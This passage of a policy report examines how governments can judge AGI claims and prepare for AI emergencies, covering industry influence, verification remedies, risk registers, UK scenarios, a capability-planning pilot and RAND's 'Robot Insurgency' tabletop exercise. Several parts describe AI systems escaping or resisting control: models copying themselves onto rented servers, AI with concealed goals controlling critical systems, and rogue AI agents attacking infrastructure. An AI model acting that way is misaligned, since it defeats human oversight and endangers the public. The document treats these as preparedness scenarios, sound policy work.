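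On this view, frightening claims help the industry as much as hopeful ones. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry's development. If a government hears that a product might end the world, it may conclude that it should own that product before its rivals do. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that these warnings also draw attention away from the systems of control that companies and states already run. It cites the UK's AISI as an example of political effort directed at extreme, hypothetical risks.

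*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI also keeps the speculation going. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise to build AGI than a promise to deliver a chip by March, because the company can always say it meant something else by AGI.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that a modest tone is no protection either. It analyses an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he was often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets, and then set out his own vision of the future at length. The paper argues that criticising others' grandiosity made his vision more credible to readers. That may be so, but neither his modesty nor the paper's analysis of it does much to show whether the vision is accurate.

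Research on regulatory capture explains how governments could come to adopt the industry's view without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. It names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from those who have it, mostly the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

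*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, examines regulatory capture in the United States. Of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed, 15 said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials discuss, and 13 named direct advocacy. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. Because the study relies on expert interviews, it doesn't measure how often capture happens.

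A company's public position can serve safety and its own sales at the same time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting openly published models, and released its own statement three days later. According to Willison (2026), Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Stopping it might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and would certainly protect a company that sells a stronger model. Anthropic also said in the statement that it had never advocated a ban on open models.

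The critics' case is strongest in explaining who benefits from talk of AGI and why officials hear so much of it. It can't show whether a particular model can hack into a power station, because a company can profit just as easily from telling the truth.

### Warnings that cost something

One reply to the critics is that developers have sometimes acted on their own warnings even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. It also kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its dispute with the Pentagon, even though competitors stood to gain from the dispute. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's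 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

It is difficult to say how much any of this hurt Anthropic. The Mythos announcement put the company in front of the Treasury and the largest American banks, which is publicity most companies would pay for, and its revenue was rising fast at the time. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic risked losing a government customer and ended up in a lawsuit. But the dispute shows only that the company meant what it said about surveillance and weapons, not that it is right about AGI.

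On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement warning that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

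akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories from that day, counts 1,134 people, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies.

The letter is good evidence that concern about AI is more than marketing. Many signatories can see unreleased models, and a researcher who owns shares in a developer would probably lose money if everyone slowed down. But the letter isn't independent of the companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Signing also committed nobody to anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*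 points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI, in a response also quoted by thezvi, said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A suspicious official might add that a coordinated slowdown could keep today's leading companies ahead.

Legislators soon adopted the wording. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the developers to work together to build the means of slowing down, which the employees had asked the government to do five weeks earlier.

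The best reply to the critics comes from outsiders who checked Anthropic's claims. The review group that examined the company's lattice papers confirmed that the attack works in theory but is harmless in practice, as the company had said. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though by less than the staff's own estimates might suggest. If AGI talk were only marketing, these outside testers should have found very little to support it.

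Like the companies that build AI, groups whose incomes it may threaten have an interest in what officials believe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and the media among these groups. A professional body therefore has a conflict of interest when it tells a minister that no machine can do its members' work.

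### How a forecast became an official statement

Ursula von der Leyen's remark that AI would approach human reasoning "next year" is an unusually well-documented case of a government adopting a company forecast. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, in Paris in February 2025, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025, she replaced "some expect" with "we expect", presenting the prediction as the Commission's own.

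The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence under its rules on access to documents. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources. They were statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI data centres run on.

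On 10 November ICCL published a letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. They described the executives' words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). They also wanted the Commission to evaluate such claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later, two of the Commission's critics counted more than 200 signatures.

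A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." That position is sensible but more cautious than the speech. Some reporting, however, overstated the speech. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) said that von der Leyen had claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, when her word was "approach".

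The remark probably did little harm in the speech itself. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, in which 90 per cent of the money would no longer be allocated years in advance. That argument doesn't depend on any forecast of AI, and she also used natural disasters as an example.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) makes a more serious charge. Both writers are AI researchers, and Shrishak works for ICCL. They found similar language in the AI Continent plan, where the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan sets out where to put public money, including into data centres full of the kind of chips that Huang sells. Shrishak and Birhane don't show that the AGI sentence changed any spending decision, and Europe might have wanted the data centres anyway.

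The letter doesn't disprove the executives' forecasts, which could still turn out to be roughly right. But the Commission was wrong to rely on people with a financial interest, drop the words "some expect" and name no source. A more neutral summary of the evidence, the first International AI Safety Report, had been published in January 2025, before either speech.

The public also learned of the sources only because a campaign group kept asking. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* warns that since December 2024 the Commission has presumed that documents from proceedings under two of its digital laws are confidential. Those laws cover competition and online platforms, so the change wouldn't have blocked this request, but it would block some others about the same companies.

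### Was OpenAI's Preparedness team disbanded?

When officials question a developer about catastrophic risk, they depend on the company having staff whose job is to know the answer. At OpenAI this was the job of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed such risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Summarising the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) commented that no single team now held the whole picture.

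"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. Both describe senior staff in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether that arrangement is still a team. A government would most need to know how many people do the work now compared with June and whether any of them can stop a release, and neither account includes this information.

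Other changes at OpenAI make the question more pressing. In February the company had confirmed that it was disbanding another group, its mission alignment team, whose leader became "chief futurist" (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). By August he had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). People leave companies for many reasons, especially before a share sale, and several commercial executives left too. But an official who had built a working relationship with OpenAI's safety staff would have had to start again with new people that summer.

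### What would let officials check?

A developer might tell a ministry that its new model can't hack into power stations, that staff are not yet using the model to build the next one, and that the company told the ministry as soon as it knew. The first claim is about the model's abilities, the second about conduct inside the company, and the third about timing, and no single remedy covers all three.

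| Remedy | What an official could verify | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State testing | Whether the version supplied can do the task, given the tools and time allowed | How the company uses the model, and any stronger version |
| Embedded outside evaluators | How staff use the model day to day, and what its internal tests found | Whatever the company may withhold or redact |
| Independent auditors | Whether the company followed its written procedures, and when it recorded an incident | Anything nobody wrote down, and whether the procedures are any good |
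| Whistleblower protection | A specific false or missing statement, if an employee reports it | Everything that no employee reports |
| In-house technical staff | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Evidence the company never sent |

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to its staff and internal systems. METR came close to this in its study of Anthropic, and could compare employees' impressions with the company's results, which no test of a finished model would have allowed. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a government forecaster would most want to read. Evaluators who need the company's invitation also have to consider whether it will invite them back. A government could reduce both problems by legally requiring developers to give access and letting evaluators report to the state without the company's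 approval.

Auditors can check the claim about timing by comparing the date in an internal log with the date of the email to the ministry. In the Medicare case, this would have revealed the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email without relying on OpenAI's account. But the company being audited usually pays the auditors, which is a long-standing problem, and the White House accord from September that provides for external auditors is voluntary.

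Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its records. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a 2024 open letter in which former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who work on managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule. It doesn't protect an engineer in another department who notices the same danger. The 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously evidently didn't want to risk retaliation, though they may not have faced any.

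Somebody in government has to understand the material that all these remedies produce. A ministry's own specialists can ask why a test allowed the model only ten attempts, or notice that a reassuring score came from an older version. But recruiting those specialists from industry brings the conflict of interest into government. In June 2026 four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, partly because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in AI. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) gives their objections.

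Academics are not always independent either. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) urged the Commission to scrutinise candidates for the AI Act's panel of experts, on the grounds that AI companies had invested heavily in university research. Excluding everyone with past industry links would leave very few people who have worked on a frontier model. Governments could keep more of these people available by requiring them to declare their interests, sell their shares and stay out of decisions about former employers, though a developer could still hire them back at several times the salary.

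## How can a government plan for something it cannot date?

With better access to developers, officials would learn more about this year's models, but not when AGI will arrive. Governments already prepare for floods, pandemics and other events whose timing they cannot predict, and they usually start by ranking them.

### Ranking threats in a risk register

A risk register is a government's list of threats, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK keeps a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it. The latest public edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

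*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the UK government ranks threats. For each threat, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have left out highly unlikely extremes. Without this common standard, they might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, where a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2 per cent and 5 means a chance above 25 per cent. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (5 to 25 per cent), which puts it near the top of the ranking.

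The method suits river floods because engineers have long records of past floods. There is no such record for AGI, so a department would have to base its likelihood score on forecasts that differ by decades.

Planning around one scenario can go wrong even for a familiar threat. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirms that the worst-case scenario assumed influenza. Officials had also considered a coronavirus, but Lord Arbuthnot recalled hearing that such a pandemic might kill up to 100 people (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). COVID-19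 had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK by the time he spoke.

The government had correctly ranked pandemics as a top risk, but its plan failed because it assumed details of the disease that turned out to be wrong. A plan for AGI based on one scenario, such as a single company's model escaping from its servers, could fail the same way. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing its method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

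### Why AGI fits the register badly

The UK Government's risk assessment now looks two years ahead for malicious threats, such as cyber attacks, and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that an earlier edition, with 89 risks, had already made this split. Critics often say that the assessment looks only two years ahead, and Mengesha and colleagues still describe it that way. This was true in December 2021, when a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. When the Lords later debated the report, one committee member complained of a bias against unlikely but severe risks. An accidental loss of control of AI would presumably fall under the five-year horizon, which runs to mid-2031 and includes many of the dates that forecasters give for AGI.

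Mengesha and colleagues also report that the assessment leaves out risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The government's public explanation of its scales mentions no such floor, although the classified version may have one. A floor that low would hardly matter for AI if experts' estimates are roughly right. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A 10 per cent chance would score 4 for likelihood, the same as the pandemic. But the experts' examples of catastrophic harm ranged from a million deaths to a loss of $100 billion. A sceptic might put the chance of the worst ones below 0.2 per cent, so officials who have to enter one score would be choosing which experts to believe.

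The way the government classifies AI is a bigger obstacle. The register scores acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. A separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 chronic risks. This classification makes sense for a slow loss of office jobs, but much less for a model that suddenly copies itself onto rented servers.

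In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them. He replied that the register described AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register did include such scenarios. The new edition in July kept the chronic label. Departments have to show how chronic risks make emergencies worse, so AI appears as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. An AI system acting without a human attacker would be hard to fit into that category.

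The gap exists despite official concern. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes the government's promise, in its first National AI Strategy, to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. But concern in a strategy document doesn't give an emergency planner a scenario to plan against.

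### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a set measure when tests reveal a set capability. Frontier developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily, but according to Mengesha and colleagues the original proposal had states in mind. A government that wanted to make one would need to:

1. name the capability and the test that measures it
2. choose the result that counts as crossing the threshold
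3. name the person who decides whether a model has crossed it
4. fix the measure and a deadline for taking it
5. make sure the necessary legal powers, staff and equipment exist beforehand.

Suppose an energy ministry commits to cutting off remote access to power-station controls within 48 hours of AISI finding that a released model can break into a replica of those controls in three attempts out of ten. The ministry can plan for this without knowing whether it will happen in 2027 or 2035, but it needs to find out now whether the stations can run without remote access, which may take months.

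Thresholds are the weak point of such plans. METR's time horizons shifted when it changed its test tasks, so a threshold set as a time horizon could trigger an emergency measure even if no model had improved. People also disagree about where to set thresholds, and Mengesha and colleagues cite climate negotiations as a case where such disagreement can block joint action. AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

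Developers have another reason to hesitate, because a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to one that made none. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. An energy ministry protecting power stations has no such competitor, but a government that promised to stop its own companies from training more capable models would face the same problem with other countries.

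If-then commitments also cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for. They work best when officials can describe a dangerous ability precisely and already know what they would do about it.

### Deep uncertainty and signposts

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Forecasts of AGI fit this description well. Planners in other fields have worked with deep uncertainty since the early 2000s. Mengesha and colleagues cite US defence, bank supervision and Dutch flood protection as examples.

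One established method is Robust Decision Making. Officials start with possible plans instead of a forecast and test each plan against many possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails and revise it to cope with more of them. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most futures to one that does best in the most likely one. They then agree on signposts, which are observations that will make them revisit the plan.

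A flood authority, for example, might raise a dyke by half a metre now and buy the land behind it, but widen the dyke only if the sea passes an agreed mark. The land costs money, but it lets the authority widen the dyke later without having to settle now how high the sea will be in 2080. In the same way, a government could hire ten more model evaluators this year and agree terms with universities for borrowing 50 specialists if an independent investigator finds that AI is speeding up research at a second developer.

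When a signpost is reached, officials review their plans, whereas under an if-then commitment they have already decided what to do. Signposts are therefore easier to agree on but also easier to ignore, since a busy ministry can always review its plans and decide to wait. It helps to decide beforehand who will hold the review and how soon.

Experts have proposed some signposts for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is an account of a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. It suggests watching for AI that can automate research and development, work independently over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions, rather than relying on academic benchmarks. That is sensible, but officials would need a much more exact definition of "contribute meaningfully"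 before they could agree that it had happened.

### The UK's five worlds

Governments can plan with some scenarios that already exist. The UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026, describing five ways the world could look in 2030. The office worked with AISI and the technology department to update scenarios it first developed in 2023. It wants departments to use the new scenarios as a shared starting point for testing their policies.

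For the 2023 set, the office chose five major uncertainties and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses six uncertainties: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces labour, and how far countries cooperate.

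| World | AI's abilities by 2030 | Economy and jobs | Security and international relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth; job losses limited to certain roles and sectors | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Modest growth; considerable job losses | Open models nearly match closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
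| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with many new jobs and people still supervising most tasks | Allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Large numbers of cognitive workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad | AI is generally safe, but the UK depends more on the US |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth with widespread job losses | The US and China race, and AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems |

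AI in the last three worlds would roughly meet RAND Europe's definition of AGI. The office deliberately gave no likelihoods, so this doesn't mean the British government sees a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2030.

Suppose a ministry plans to retrain redundant clerks as programmers. Even in Slow Burn, the scenario with the least capable AI, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The plan therefore looks poor in all five scenarios, and the ministry can drop it without deciding which is most likely.

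The scenarios are less useful for emergencies. They describe the general state of the world in 2030 and assume that the UK government does nothing to change it. An official who reads about Take-Off learns that AI systems might resist control, but not which agency would notice or whether it could order a cloud company to switch them off. The office encourages departments to write more specific scenarios for their own areas. It reports that departments have used the earlier set widely, but it names no policy in its summary that changed as a result.

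### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning means deciding what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, rather than planning for only one. Emergency services already work partly this way, since a team that can evacuate a town is useful in a flood, a chemical leak or a large fire.

In the UK, the National Capabilities Assessment examines 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office describes it as an internal check on how ready the government is for its reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the assessment's findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The government says it is addressing the "systemic findings" but hasn't published them. Because the assessment starts from the worst-case scenarios, it probably tests readiness for an AI emergency only as far as that emergency resembles one of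 them, such as a cyber attack or a power cut.

The choice of scenarios matters a great deal. In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

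Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce with no direct funding, tried to apply capability-based planning to AI in the summer of 2026. They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions, or axes, which gave eight combinations of answers per class. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination and, where several fitted, chose the most severe.

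| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or diffuse? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI in this way? | Does the AI act alone or with human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised? | Is access concentrated or diffuse? |
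| AI and cyber attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated or diffuse? | Does the AI act alone or with human approval? |

Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper puts the full set at 28 in one place and 29 in another, without explaining the difference. The team used the axes to spread the scenarios widely and to make its choices visible. A different team would have picked other axes and found other gaps.

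The team then listed 65 capabilities. Each is an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. To rate a capability in a scenario, the team answered three yes-or-no questions, which it calls gates:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government put it together in time, without specific preparation?
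- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

It also gave two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the harm done by the government's own action, from only financial and operational costs (1) to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the original threat (3). Each scenario also has a severity (S), where 1 is a national crisis, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to humanity's existence.

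A government can then rank the capabilities by counting the scenarios that satisfy a rule. For the no-regrets count, a scenario s counts if the capability applies there, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and has externalities of at most 2:

no-regrets count = |{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

| Rule | Conditions | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that help in many crises without backfiring |
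| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Capabilities that cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Capabilities that have no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Capabilities that have no substitute in the most severe crises |

The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. It calls the results illustrative and holds the ranking "lightly". Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in one of the 28 scenarios (4 per cent) and cutting off a deployed system counted in nine (32 per cent).

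Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a larger study, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The pilot is weak evidence of that stability, both because it was small and because four of the five rules require effectiveness of at least 2, so they were likely to produce similar rankings whatever the ratings. The fifth rule, decisive-only, changes that requirement, and it was the one that changed the order.

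The team judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. It found that the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62 per cent) and concentration of power (57 per cent). The gap was smaller for biology (38 per cent) and cyber attacks (36 per cent), where existing agencies could do part of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had 11 of them might still fail.

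The pilot doesn't show how well any real government would do, because the team assumed a generally competent one. It also doesn't show when officials should invest. Completing the full table would take thousands of expert judgements. The team tried using language models as additional raters, but it wants to check them against experts before relying on them.

### Two capabilities and four scenarios

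An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a government can afford either an emergency contact network, which brings agencies and developers together within an hour, or a legal power to shut down AI systems on rented servers. Each cell in the table below gives effectiveness, then externalities.

| Scenario | Contact network (E, X) | Shutdown power (E, X) |
|---|---|---|
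| Criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A group already has a pathogen designed with AI | 2, 1 | Not applicable |
| A model copies itself onto rented servers | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A minister uses AI agents to bypass parliament | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **No-regrets count** | **3** | **2** |
| **Decisive-only count** | **0** | **2** |

The contact network ranks first on the no-regrets count because it helps a little in three crises, while the shutdown power ranks first under the decisive-only rule because it can end two of them. The shutdown power also does some good in the last scenario, but the minister who holds it could use it against critics. Its externalities score there is therefore 3, and that benefit doesn't count under either rule.

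Neither rule accounts for cost. A capability that costs billions can still score 1 for externalities, because that score allows any financial cost. Every scenario in the table is also a crisis, as in the pilot, so the table has no column for a future in which the government pays for years of readiness and nothing happens. A high no-regrets count therefore shows that a capability would help in many emergencies, but not that the government would never regret paying for it.

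### Should governments plan for AGI at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They recommend general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points that can fail.

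The 2021 Lords committee had taken a similar view of resilience. It wanted the government to focus less on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. The UK Government already plans partly in this way, with stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many emergencies share.

The poor state of existing plans strengthens the objection. On 16 November 2026 another Lords committee found that plans were largely out of date and dealt with emergencies one at a time (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). The committee wanted regular stress tests to become a legal duty. It also listed malicious AI activity among the threats that could set off a chain of emergencies (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). If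 officials still need to rewrite the plan for a long power cut, it is reasonable to ask why they should spend time on AGI.

Other critics worry that planning for AGI draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Noema's essay on the politics of superintelligence made this complaint about AISI. Views at the meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists included the position that AGI is too distant or incoherent an idea to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Most participants drew the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty and favoured "no-regrets" actions, which they thought would be valuable whatever the timeline. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-hosted and funded the meeting, so the broad agreement is not very surprising.

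The participants' answer works well for cheap measures that deal with present problems. An inbox monitored around the clock would have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach to officials sooner. It would also help if ordinary hackers attacked or a far more capable model escaped. Specialists who can question a developer's test results are useful for overseeing today's chatbots too. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to either measure.

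General resilience won't cover everything. Backup generators keep a hospital running after a cyber attack, whoever launched it, but they don't help anyone find copies of a model on rented servers in four countries. The few people who gave ratings in the pilot also saw larger gaps for loss of control than for biology or cyber attacks, although they were already worried about AI.

### Where no-regrets actions stop working

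Some measures are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' options include a government-wide centre for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. It might be a good idea, but calling it a no-regrets action is misleading, because it would take staff from other work, and a government that turned out not to need it would have reason to regret the cost.

Other measures pay off only if AGI is near. Suppose a standby system to replace the incomes of millions of office workers costs £100 million a year for five years, and would save £5 billion if AGI arrived within that time but nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI in those five years is above 10 per cent (£500 million ÷ £5 billion). Officials don't need an exact forecast, only a view on whether the chance is clearly above or below 10 per cent. Lifland and colleagues would say it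 is far above, and someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would probably say it is below. Ministers have to take a side in this disagreement to decide on such a measure.

The two sides also disagree about whether some measures are protective or harmful. Restricting the release of open-weight models could keep a dangerous ability from criminals, but it could also deprive hospitals and small companies of tools to defend themselves and strengthen the few companies that remain. Counting scenarios cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides would score the externalities differently.

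A government can sometimes avoid choosing between acting early and waiting by completing part of a measure in advance. It could draft a law on emergency shutdowns, let Parliament debate the safeguards before there is an emergency, and hold the final vote only when an agreed signpost appears. This would take some months of lawyers' and legislators' time. It doesn't work for every measure. A secure laboratory that takes three years to build is no use half-built, so officials would have to start it before they knew whether they needed it.

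## What have exercises with officials shown?

Governments can also rehearse for a crisis in a tabletop exercise, which is a discussion-based simulation. Officials play ministers or advisers and have to recommend something before the session ends, whereas they can read *AI Scenarios 2030* without having to decide anything.

### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers write a scenario, divide it into turns and give each player a role, such as finance minister or head of an intelligence service. At the start of each turn, an expert briefs the players on the latest events. The players ask questions, argue about what is happening and agree on a recommendation, while notetakers record what the players say they lack. The organisers then make the situation worse or change it unexpectedly, and the players decide again. In the debrief, the players review their first decisions and discuss what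 preparation would have helped.

Organisers deliberately withhold some information from the players. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote a briefing for the facilitators of a crisis exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), is marked "Do not distribute to the players" and includes what the attackers did before the exercise began.

An exercise can reveal that a plan is missing. If ten experienced officials can't say who would order a power company to disconnect its control systems, either nobody has that job or the people who need to know haven't heard about it. But an exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, and because the organisers decide what happens next, it can't show that a recommendation would have worked.

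### "Robot Insurgency"

RAND, the US research institute that includes RAND Europe, ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise with four groups over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions that needed no preparation from the players. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

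In the first turn of the game, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

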